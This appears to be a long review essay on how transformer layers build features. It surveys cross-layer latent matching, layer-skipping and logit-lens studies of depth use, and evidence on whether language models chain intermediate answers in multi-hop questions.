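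The post proposes a check for whether layers build one feature together or compute different features in successive steps. If an early layer writes in a direction largely perpendicular to the later layer's, the early layer is computing a different, intermediate feature. This check works for the hand-built network, where each variable has its own direction. It is less decisive in a language model, because the crosscoder results suggest that MLPs can move a feature to another direction without changing its meaning.

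### Matching latents by direction

Another approach is to train a separate dictionary for each layer and look for pairs of latents with similar decoder directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this comparison to two language models. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) applies it to Geneformer, a transformer trained on records of which genes are active in single cells.

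| Model | Cosine that counts as a match | Layer 0 to 1 | Layer 1 to 2 | Later neighbouring layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3 | 13% | 84% | 60–70% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.3 | 17% | 48% | over 95% |
| Geneformer | 0.7 | 2.5% | 2–3% | 2–3% |

Both language models have a sharp break after their first layer. Cho and colleagues link this break to the identity of single tokens, which the first layer represents before attention has added much context. In GPT-2 Small, that layer contains 91 percent of the latents that respond to just one word. From the second layer on, most latents have a match in the next layer.

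Kendiukhov concludes from the much lower figures for Geneformer that the model rebuilds its biological features at every layer. But the comparison with language models is unfair because the thresholds for a match differ. The cosine of 0.3 used for GPT-2 allows an angle of about 73 degrees, while the 0.7 used for Geneformer allows only about 46. The looser threshold is just three times the typical similarity of a random pair, and each latent in GPT-2 has 24,576 candidates to match, so some of those matches may be accidental. At the stricter threshold, even dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose trained on the same layer shared fewer than half of their latents, so some of the mismatch between Geneformer's layers must come from the dictionaries.

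Even so, 2 to 3 percent is far below that level, so Geneformer's directions probably change a great deal between layers, though the model may not be discarding its features and building new ones. Kendiukhov also checked which latents tend to be active together in layers five or six apart. Between 97 and 99.8 percent of latents in the earlier layer were active together with at least one latent in the later layer more than eight times as often as chance would predict. Information evidently continues through the network, but the test is not very demanding, because each latent needs only one such partner among some 4,600.

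Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, compare the directions of latents to trace where each one comes from. For each latent in the residual stream after a layer, they find the closest match in the stream before that layer, in the attention output and in the MLP output. A match only in the earlier stream suggests that the model carried the feature over. If the attention or MLP output also has a match, the layer probably processed the feature. If only those outputs have a match, the feature is probably new. Repeating this layer by layer produces a graph of each latent's origins.

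In Gemma 2 2B, many active latents in the first six layers had no active predecessor. The share of latents carried over from earlier layers began to rise around layer 16, and the share coming only from the MLP fell after layer 18. To test the links between latents, the researchers removed a latent's closest match and checked whether the latent switched off. It did so much more often than when they removed one of the five closest matches at random, so similarity is useful for finding a latent's causes.

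Matching latents by decoder cosine similarity misses some causes. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, studied one layer of Pythia-160M with separate dictionaries for the residual stream before the layer, the MLP's output and the residual stream after the layer. They looked for cases where a latent in the earlier stream and a latent in the MLP's output together predict a latent in the later stream. To test each case, they removed the MLP latent's contribution and measured how much the later latent changed.

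In 38,125 of about 263,000 cases, the later latent changed by at least two standard deviations. In 88 percent of these, neither of the two earlier latents had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the later one, and in 62 percent neither reached 0.4. A high cosine between the MLP latent and the later one still predicted a strong effect, which appeared in 70 percent of such cases, but a low cosine was little evidence either way.

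The geometry makes this less surprising. If a feature's direction is an equal mixture of three perpendicular directions, its cosine with each of them is only 0.58. Also, removing the MLP latent changes the encoder's input, while the cosine compares decoder directions. Encoder and decoder directions can differ a lot when features overlap.

The same effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked cases in that model, and both cosines were below 0.7 in 54 percent of those with strong effects. Another result, from Pythia, is more relevant to joint construction. When they removed the latent in the earlier stream, the MLP latent changed by at least two standard deviations in 92 percent of the 4,096 top-ranked pairs. In these pairs, what the MLP writes depends on features already in the stream, as one would expect from successive steps. Because only top-ranked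 pairs were tested, parallel work may be common in others.

### Components made of weights

Whether several layers build a feature together depends on their weights. Shi and colleagues describe methods that split up the weights instead of the activations. Attribution-based parameter decomposition splits them into simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. A component can include parts of several weight matrices, so a mechanism that spans three layers can count as one component. The method recovered such mechanisms in small artificial networks where they were already known. A successor that needs less compute breaks the weights into pieces that each lie within a single matrix, but it doesn't settle how to group the pieces when the groups aren't known in advance.

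A later version, adversarial parameter decomposition, split a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters into roughly 6,500 to 7,000 active pieces, whether the researchers allowed half or four times the standard number. Because this count stayed stable, while the number of active latents in transcoders kept growing with the size of the dictionary, the pieces are a better candidate for a fixed list than most dictionaries are. But the method also marks some pieces as unimportant for a given input, and removing any combination of those should have little effect on the model's output. A deliberate search found combinations whose removal changed the output drastically.

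No one knows how many features a network could spread across its layers. The results on superposition relate the number of features to the width of a single activation, and Shi and colleagues found no published bound for features that several layers hold together. Adding up the widths of all the layers would not give a bound, because each state of the residual stream is largely a copy of the one before. In Llama 3 8B, whatever earlier layers have written about a token also has to fit into the same 4,096 numbers when a later layer reads it. Spreading computation across layers might therefore let a model compute more features without increasing how many the stream can hold at once.

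## What is lost when late layers of a language model are skipped

Extra layers could let a language model compute features that a shallower model lacks, or they could let it compute much the same features more accurately. On the first view, each layer builds new features from those of the layer before, as the car neuron in InceptionV1 combines windows and wheels. On the second, which researchers call iterative inference, the layers keep adjusting one estimate. Skipping a layer is a simple way to compare these views, because later layers should go badly wrong if they build on what the skipped layer computed, whereas the result should be only a little less accurate if the layers just adjust an estimate.

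### Refinement in image networks

Iterative inference began as an explanation for residual networks, image classifiers in which each block of layers adds its output to a running vector. Removing a layer from a residual network usually did little harm, whereas removing any layer from a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without a running vector, reduced its accuracy to chance. Even shuffling the layers of a 110-layer residual network often raised its error only slightly.

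In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016), Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber proposed that successive blocks estimate the same features. Let *A* be the value the blocks are estimating for a feature, and *a*ₖ the feature's value after block *k*. If the blocks refine one estimate, *a*ₖ − *A* should average zero over many inputs and vary less after each block. A 50-layer residual network roughly met both conditions in three of its four stages (runs of blocks that use vectors of the same size). Greff and colleagues expected new kinds of features to appear between stages, so even the original proposal allowed for new computation.

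Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, explained why training might favour refinement. If a block adds a small vector *F*(*h*) to the activation *h*, the loss (the error that training reduces) changes by about

*F*(*h*)·∇*L*(*h*),

where ∇*L*(*h*) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training should therefore favour outputs that point the other way. The researchers found this tendency in all blocks, and most strongly in the higher ones, which mainly corrected pictures that the network had only narrowly misclassified. In some of the networks, the first few blocks changed the activations much more, and removing them was catastrophic.

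The gradient argument doesn't quite distinguish between the two views, because a block that computes a new and useful feature also lowers the loss. Both views can also be true of the same network, and *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) calls them "non-competing".

### Four stages of inference

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models typically kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top predictions. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model. The last layers were also sensitive, but the middle ones were not. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one, which suggests that neighbouring layers often don't depend on each other's output.

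From these results and earlier work, they proposed four stages:

- In detokenization, early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention in these layers goes mostly to nearby tokens.
- In feature engineering, the model builds features of meaning. A linear probe for whether "bank" means the same thing in two sentences works best in the middle layers, when the model's prediction is still very uncertain.
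- In prediction ensembling, which starts around the middle, many neurons each raise the probability of particular tokens.
- In residual sharpening, the final layers lower the probability of unlikely tokens and remove features that are no longer useful.

On this account, the model mostly builds new features in its first half and adjusts a prediction in its second, though the later stages can still involve concepts. Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict from neurons in GPT-2 XL whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on the best single neurons did about as well as the model's own predictions, and probes on groups of neurons did better.

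The boundaries between stages are approximate, and two stages can overlap in one layer. The published version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), calls the last stage "residual calibration" and presents the scheme as a hypothesis.

### Reading a prediction before the last layer

A language model makes its prediction by rescaling the final state of the residual stream and multiplying it by a matrix *W*, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blogger known as nostalgebraist applied the same step to the stream after earlier layers:

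lens(*h*ₗ) = *W* · norm(*h*ₗ),

where *h*ₗ is the stream after layer *l*. This is the logit lens, named after the scores, which researchers call logits. In GPT-2, the early guesses were often wrong but sensible. For a text that continued "an autoregressive language model", the lens read "oreceptor" after "aut" in some layers and "oregressive" in later ones. By the middle of the network, the final answer was usually among the top candidates.

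Nostalgebraist suggests that training encourages such gradual change. Most transformers are trained with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the size of a layer's weights is proportional to the change it makes. A change of 1 in one layer then adds 1² = 1 to the penalty, while four layers making changes of 0.25 each add only 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 in total. This gives some reason to expect a computation to spread over several layers even if one layer could do it.

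The lens shows only what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. In a text that repeats "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the lens's top prediction only in the last layers. The model must have kept the information in earlier layers in a form the lens did not reveal. The lens can also fail because early layers represent things along different directions than the final layer does. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced a version that first applies a trained linear correction for each layer, which found meaningful predictions much earlier.

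### The second half of Llama

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, combined several such measures, mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They started with the size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream it adds to:

‖*c*ₗ‖ / ‖*h*ₗ‖,

where *h*ₗ is the stream as it enters layer *l* and *c*ₗ is what the layer adds. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. Some decline is expected, because the stream grows as layers add to it and weight decay discourages later layers from growing to match. The abrupt drop is more interesting.

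The researchers then computed the cosine similarity between *c*ₗ and *h*ₗ. A value near zero suggests that the layer adds something new, a negative value that it erases existing content, and a positive value that it strengthens that content. The similarity was mostly positive in the early layers, mostly negative in the rest of the first half, and mostly positive from around the middle onward.

But a positive cosine doesn't rule out a new feature. Suppose the stream is (10, 0) and a layer adds (1, 1). The contribution is 14 percent as long as the stream, and its cosine with the stream is 0.71, so by both measures the layer appears to slightly strengthen what is already there. Yet the value along the second axis has gone from 0 to 1, and a later layer could read it. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the test misses new features when a layer also strengthens or erases old ones, and that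 superposition makes the test harder to interpret.

Layer skipping is better evidence because it tests whether other layers use the contribution. The researchers passed the input of layer *s* straight to the next layer and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed:

‖*c*ₗ − *c*ₗ′‖ / ‖*c*ₗ‖,

where *c*ₗ′ is the contribution of layer *l* when the model skips layer *s*. They took the largest change over all tokens and prompts, in case some layers matter only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers after it. Yet it affected the model's predictions about as much as skipping an earlier one did. The late layers therefore do useful work, but they seem to do it mostly independently of each other.

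In another version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to some point in the text and measured the effects on later tokens. Those tokens can use what the layer computed for earlier tokens only through attention in subsequent layers. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had hardly any effect, apart from a few at the very top. Consistent with this, the logit lens's predictions began to approach the model's final ones at about the halfway point. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the next-token prediction, without computing results for reuse.

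### Harder problems and deeper models

If later layers build on earlier results, problems with more steps should need more of them. To test this, the researchers averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by the layer's importance *e*ₗ for later tokens:

depth score = Σ *l*·*e*ₗ / Σ *e*ₗ.

The score should rise if the model relies more on later layers. It did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of steps in multi-hop questions, which require intermediate facts that the question doesn't state. In another test, on simple arithmetic, the researchers replaced the activation at one token with an uninformative average. All the tokens in the problem mattered until about the middle of the model, and there was no sign that later steps of the calculation used later layers.

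This is evidence against one way a model could compose results, which is to do more of the work in later layers when a problem is harder. A model could instead have a fixed set of layers that do several steps whenever a problem requires them. If a written solution spells out its intermediate results, each token may need only a short calculation, even in a hard problem. Decoding intermediate answers from the activations, or swapping concepts in the middle layers, tests for composition more directly.

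Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) report in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that harder predictions need more layers. Using the tuned lens, they found that common function words appeared among the top predictions in earlier layers than nouns and verbs did. When a factual answer had several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token needed more layers than the others.

In multiple-choice questions, the allowed answers became the model's top predictions in the first half of its layers, and it chose between them in the second half. The researchers checked this by taking activations from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" and patching them into a question with the answers A to D. The model still answered with a letter after they patched an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" after they patched a late one.

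Gupta, Yeung and colleagues look for the first layer at which a prediction becomes readable, whereas the depth score measures which layers affect later tokens. An easy word could become readable early even though the same layers still contribute at every token.

Csordás and colleagues also asked what a deeper model does with its extra layers. They trained linear maps from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, the middle of the small model best predicted the middle of the large one. They infer that the large model does the same kind of computation in smaller steps. But even the best-matching layer can leave much of the large model's activation unexplained, and a feature that only the large model computes would hardly affect the error if it made up a small part of the activation.

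Most of the experiments used only ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, and the depth scores used 20 examples per level. The linear maps compare a single pair of models. The newer Qwen 3 models used more of their layers than Llama did, but the number still didn't change with the problem. The largest, Qwen 3 32B, differed in that its early layers worked mostly independently and its later layers used their results. Small models that the researchers trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more depth for later steps, so transformers can do this, and something about how the large models learn may discourage it.

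### How much depth is effective

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tried to measure how much of a model's depth goes into building features. They defined the end of this effective depth in three ways: the layer where the average cosine turns from negative to positive, the layer where the lens's distance from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the layer where at least 30 percent of the lens's top five tokens match the final ones. The table shows effective depth as a share of all layers for ordinary Qwen 2.5 chat models on GSM8K.

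| Parameters | Layers | Cosine turns positive | Distance halves | Top five begin to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

On the cosine measure, the share of effective layers changes little with model size, so larger models have more of both effective and ineffective layers. The share also changed little when models were trained to write out long chains of reasoning. Effective depth ended at layer 30 on the cosine measure in both the 14-billion-parameter base model and its long-reasoning version. Competition mathematics did not use much more depth than everyday language. Hu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models do better because they reason over more text, without deeper computation at each token.

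The three definitions give very different estimates of how many of a model's layers are spare. In the 32-billion-parameter model, over a quarter of the layers are spare by the cosine measure, but only about a twentieth are by the top-five-token measure. The measures can also be unstable. For one small reasoning model on GSM8K, effective depth ended at layer 1 by the distance measure and at layer 23 by the top-five-token measure. A layer can still compute something new after the prediction has started to resemble the final one, so none of these cut-offs marks where the model stops building features.

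### Many similar layers

If late layers mostly refine, it is less obvious why deeper models perform better. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, suggest that many layers make similar estimates and that their errors partly cancel. They fitted about 200 results from earlier training runs with the formula

loss = *a*/*m*^α + *b*/*ℓ*^β + *c*/*D*^γ + *L*₀,

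where *m* is the width of the model, *ℓ* its number of layers and *D* the amount of training data. The other symbols are constants. They found β = 1.2 ± 0.3, so the part of the loss that depends on depth is roughly proportional to 1/*ℓ*. Doubling the number of layers about halves it.

Averaging across layers predicts that excess loss, the loss above its minimum, is inversely proportional to the number of layers. If *ℓ* layers each make an estimate with an independent error of typical size σ, the average of those estimates has an error of about σ/√*ℓ*. Near the best prediction, excess loss grows with the square of the error, so it is proportional to σ²/*ℓ*.

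The activations look consistent with this. Most middle layers turn the residual stream by similar small angles, which shrink as models get deeper, and the changes made by neighbouring layers are barely related. If the layers were taking small steps along one smooth path, these changes should be more alike, and in theory the loss should fall as 1/*ℓ*³ after enough training. In small artificial networks, the exponent was near 3 when they were trained to imitate such a path and near 1 when they were trained to imitate layers with unrelated weights.

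Liu and colleagues can't exclude another mechanism that would produce the same exponent. They also accept that layers may form groups with different functions and that averaging may happen within each group. In Pythia-12b, they corrupted the name in "The Space Needle is in downtown" and restored one activation at a time to see which ones brought back the answer "Seattle". Two groups of layers mattered, an early one that seems to retrieve information about the building and a later one that extracts the city. A feature could then be spread across the layers of one group and still come before or after the features of other groups. Such a model would build new features from one group to the next, even if adding layers only made each group larger.

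If layers in a group are nearly interchangeable, one layer used repeatedly should be able to replace them. Rezaei Balef and colleagues tested this on a transformer for tabular data and found that a single repeated layer performed about as well as six separate ones, with a fifth of the parameters. This shows that the layers don't need different weights, but the repeated layer may still compute something new on each pass.

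### Scoring an answer or writing one

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on the same exam questions in different ways. When they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, only removing the earliest layers did much damage. Removing middle and late layers also caused substantial drops in performance when the model had to generate text until it reached an answer.

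How much a layer mattered also depended on the task. When the task was to look up a value in a list, removing one of the first few layers of Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, while removing a later one had almost no effect. On GSM8K math problems, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 from Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy sharply, by over 50 points in the worst case. Song and colleagues conclude that shallow layers are enough for likelihood scores and retrieval, but that reasoning and generation need the middle and deep layers.

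Skipping layers harms long solutions more than multiple-choice answers partly because errors accumulate. Suppose that removing a layer changes the model's choice at 1 percent of tokens. A multiple-choice answer that depends on one token then changes 1 percent of the time. If the changes are independent, the chance that nothing changes in a 200-token solution is only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. Many changes would be harmless, but one wrong number can make the rest of the solution wrong.

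This also makes the results easier to reconcile with the Llama experiments. Csordás and colleagues measured effects on later tokens in a fixed text, so a changed prediction never became part of the model's input, as it does during generation. Late layers can therefore matter a great deal to a long solution just by improving the choice of each token, even if later tokens never use those layers' internal results.

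The drops also don't show that the late layers do the reasoning. Layer 35 is the last layer of Qwen3-8B, and Lad and colleagues had found last layers to be unusually sensitive even on ordinary text. Removing it may mostly impair the model's ability to turn finished results into words. Layer 23 is a better candidate for a reasoning step, since it lies about two thirds of the way through. One could test whether removing it does equal damage to a long piece of writing that needs no calculation. In Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K performance depended most on the shallow and middle layers, so where the important layers lie also varies between models.

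### Small, rare and replaceable contributions

A layer's average contribution can be small because the layer does little, or because it does something important on few inputs. A layer that changes the residual stream by 30 percent at one token in a hundred, and not at all elsewhere, has an average contribution of 0.3 percent. Csordás and colleagues therefore used the largest effect instead of the average, but their ten mathematics problems could still leave out the inputs where a layer matters. If one problem in a hundred needs a particular computation, a random sample of ten will contain none that do about 90 percent of the time. Mathematics problems also wouldn't reveal a layer that matters only for French verse.

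Skipping one layer can also make its normal role seem smaller than it is, just as removing one of many units that respond to airplanes may change little. Later layers sometimes make up for the skipped layer's missing output, which researchers call self-repair.

Removing several layers together can be far more damaging. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) tested LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in missing tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA kept 94 percent of its accuracy on GSM8K without eight carefully chosen layers, but only 40 percent when the selection could include consecutive layers. The layers LLaDA could best do without were mostly in the first 40 to 60 percent of the model, whereas Llama's less-used layers were in the second half. The location of a model's spare layers may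 therefore depend on how it learns to produce text.

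## Whether later layers use the answers of earlier ones

Skipping a layer can show that later layers depend on it, but not what information they use from it. Two-hop questions, which have an unstated intermediate answer, allow a more specific test. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a person works out that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then recalls his mother's name. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for the same two steps inside language models in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024). Neither the question nor the reply mentions Stevie Wonder, so if a representation of him appears in the activations, the model must have produced it.

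The answer is *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *x* is the song, *f* finds its singer and *g* finds a person's mother. If the model finds the singer first, *f*(*x*) should appear in earlier layers than the answer, and replacing it with another singer should make the model name that singer's mother.

A correct answer to a two-step question is weak evidence that the model took both steps, because it may have used a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), Yang, Kassner and colleagues asked models which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the answer, the United States, just because many texts mention it together with Johansson. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

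### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known evidence for real intermediate steps comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They imitated the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million latents and drew a graph of the latents that were active on this sentence. An arrow from latent *s* to latent *t* has the strength

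*A* = *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ,

where *a*ₛ is the value of *s*, and *w*ₛₜ adds up all the direct routes from what *s* writes to what *t* reads. The arrows into a latent add up to its value before the cut-off, so the researchers could work backwards from "Austin".

They then grouped related latents by hand. One path led from latents for Dallas to latents for Texas. The Texas latents, together with latents for saying the name of a capital, promoted latents for saying "Austin". The graph also had arrows straight from Dallas to Austin, bypassing Texas.

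A graph of the transcoder is only a hypothesis about Claude, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents weakened, the latents for saying a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the latents for saying a capital, Claude gave answers that weren't capitals.

To replace Texas with California, the researchers first found the California latents by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. Then, on the Dallas sentence, they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones, and the model output "Sacramento". Other replacements also worked, though some that were not US states needed a stronger intervention.

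This is good evidence that later layers use the state to find the capital. It is weakened slightly because the Texas latents also promote "Austin" directly, and the California latents may do the same for "Sacramento" whatever the question is. But the model stopped naming capitals when the researchers suppressed the latents for saying a capital, so the state alone can't determine the answer.

### What the tracing leaves out

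Ameisen and colleagues report that the transcoder's reconstruction error for Haiku was 21.7 percent. The graph represents the missing part as error nodes, which influence other nodes, but the method can't trace what causes them. In the 18-layer model, only 61 percent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. To make a graph readable, the researchers also remove about nine tenths of its nodes, which loses roughly another fifth of the explanation.

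The method also takes the attention patterns as given. Claude correctly chose option B when asked what year the Second World War ended, but the graph showed only that it had copied the letter from the correct option. The graph left out how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that step determined where attention went. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

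Lindsey and colleagues report getting satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the graphs for those prompts capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas example therefore shows that Claude can chain two facts internally, but not how often it does.

A cross-layer transcoder's graph also reveals little about which layers perform the computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer version collapsed into latents in the first layer. In the single-layer graph, Copenhagen latents also activated a Denmark latent, after which the two concepts kept strengthening each other. A graph that shows Dallas leading to Texas could hide a similar interaction, with the second step beginning before the first has finished.

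*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) adds evidence from attention heads that carry the intermediate answer to the point where the model gives its final one. A head counts as one of these only if it matters when the model has to infer the intermediate answer but not when the question supplies it. In one example, the researchers gave the model a question in Korean about the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country. When they patched an activation from the layer of one such head into another prompt, the model wrote "Australia" in English.

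### Correct answers without a visible intermediate

Some two-hop answers show no sign of an intermediate step. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, used the logit lens on Llama 3 3B, with only questions whose two steps the model could answer separately. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite became readable before the Spanish word. But when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director never became readable, even when the model got the year right.

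Most examples were clearly of one kind or the other, with the intermediate either strongly readable or almost absent in 82 percent of them. The direct kind was more common in tasks where adding one fixed vector to the question's embedding (its starting vector) came close to the vector for the answer. This correlation was fairly strong (*r*² = 0.65) and suggests the model can sometimes learn the combined relation as if it were a single fact. The lens could have missed some intermediates, but a second way of reading the activations and a set of interventions gave similar results.

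In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that answers can also become readable in the wrong order. They tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four hops, using only those where the model got the whole question and every separate step right. They inserted each activation into a prompt that makes the model describe whatever is at that position, then checked which names appeared in the description. The table gives the average earliest layer at which a name became readable in Llama 3. The first intermediate answer was read at the name the question starts from, and the final answer at the last token of the question.

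| Hops | First intermediate | Final answer | Questions where the final answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

The last column covers only questions where both names became readable. On average, the final answer became readable before the first intermediate only on four-hop questions. GPT-J kept the expected order even on those, with the first intermediate at layer 5.4 on average and the final answer at layer 9.5, although it answered only 42 four-hop questions correctly.

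Chance can also easily distort the earliest layer at which an answer appears. If a common name such as "France" came up by accident in 3 percent of readings, it would appear in at least one of Llama's 32 layers for 62 percent of questions. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after discarding the 90 percent of readings that were least similar to the question. Llama's four-hop averages stayed inverted, but by a smaller margin.

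Their explanation is that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, and that attention in later layers extracts the relevant ones. The words near the end of a long question may be enough to bring up a plausible answer before the model has worked through the chain. They write the probability of the correct answer roughly as

*P*(answer) ≈ *P*(chain) × *P*(step 1) × … × *P*(step *n*) + *P*(direct) × *P*(answer | direct) + other routes.

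If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, a chain of four succeeds only 66 percent of the time, so the direct route probably matters more in questions with more steps.

To check whether the early answer has any effect, they added noise to the name at the start of the question and saved the resulting activations. They then patched these, one at a time, into a normal run. In GPT-J, patching early layers at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer more than patching them at the starting name, especially for longer questions. In Llama 3, patching early layers at the last few tokens had much less effect than patching them at the name. So Llama 3, which shows the clearer inversion, seems to depend less on what its early layers compute at the end of the question. Its early answer may be mostly a guess that later layers hardly use.

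### Reading order and causal order

The order in which answers become readable doesn't show whether later layers use the earlier ones. Suppose "Dallas" activates "Texas" in layer 4 and, by a separate route, "Austin" in layer 10. The two become readable in the expected order, but replacing "Texas" with "California" doesn't change the answer, because the model never used "Texas" to compute it. Now suppose a weak shortcut makes "Austin" faintly readable in layer 3, while most of the support for it arrives in layer 12 by way of "Texas". "Austin" becomes readable before "Texas", yet replacing "Texas" changes the answer.

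A layer can't affect the layers before it, so if the model first represented Texas in layer 12, that representation couldn't have affected layer 3. But researchers observe only when a particular method can read a name, and the model may have represented it earlier in a form that the method misses. Depth scores, which did not rise with the number of hops, leave the same uncertainty because they measure which layers matter, not which intermediate answers those layers use.

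Layer-order inversion is therefore good evidence that a model does not always finish one step before starting the next. It is compatible with the Dallas result, where a chain and a shortcut both contributed to the answer.

### Knowing both facts and failing to chain them

Models often fail two-hop questions even when they can answer both parts. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests, this happened on 72 percent of such questions for the smallest Llama 3 model and 39 percent for the largest. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a larger gap for newly trained models with up to 8 billion parameters. These models gave a person's birth year correctly at least 99.1 percent of the time when they needed only one fact. When they had to get it through another person born in the same year, most scored close to chance and the best was right about 50 percent of the time. Much larger recent models do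 better, and some can answer four- or five-hop questions without writing out any steps.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained existing models on invented facts, which rules out shortcuts from earlier training. The models could not chain two invented facts. They could sometimes chain an invented fact with a real one, so the difficulty probably lies in how they had stored the invented facts.

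Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, suggest that a model may represent the same entity differently as an answer and as the start of a question. They trained small transformers on facts of the form (*a*, *r*₁) → *b* and (*b*, *r*₂) → *c*, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are relations such as "singer of" and "mother of", then tested them on (*a*, *r*₁, *r*₂) → *c*, which the models had never seen. A model has to produce an activation that gives *b* a high score when *b* is the answer, and use the vector that represents *b* as an input when *b* starts the question. The training doesn't require that activation and that vector to be alike.

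Patching confirmed the mismatch. Lin and colleagues took the activation from which the model was about to answer *b* and substituted it for *b* in the second question. The model failed to answer *c*, whichever layer they used. They then added training examples in which both the input and the correct output are *b*, which they call an identity bridge. After that, patching worked and the models could answer two-hop questions. When they kept only some of these examples, accuracy closely followed the share they kept.

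Lin and colleagues think the models had mostly learned a shortcut rather than how to reason in two steps. They show how this works in a one-layer model that keeps a row of scores for each input token, with one score for every possible answer. The model adds up the rows of the tokens in the question and picks the answer with the highest total. With the added examples, the row for *b* has high scores for both *b* and *c*. The row for *a* must have a high score for *b*, and because training favours weights that reuse the same patterns, it gets a raised score for *c* as well. The model then goes from *a* to *c* without looking anything up about *b*. Without the added examples, the rows for *a* and *b* have no such overlap, and they prove that the model fails.

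This shortcut becomes less reliable when each *a* has several first relations leading to different answers. With one relation, the transformers were almost always right, but accuracy fell steadily as the number rose to nine. Stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights restored much of the lost accuracy. They also brought the activation for (*a*, *r*₁) closer to the one for *b*, which looks more like a real intermediate step.

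*Feature Resemblance* (2026) also proves, for a simplified setting, that a model needs such identity examples. The training data of a large language model probably contains many equivalents, since ordinary text often repeats names.

### Present in one layer, unreadable in another

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied where the second fact has to be. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts and about 270,000 two-hop questions built from most of those facts. The remaining facts appeared only on their own. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had been part of other two-hop questions in training, even when the first fact had not. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed close to chance however long they trained the model.

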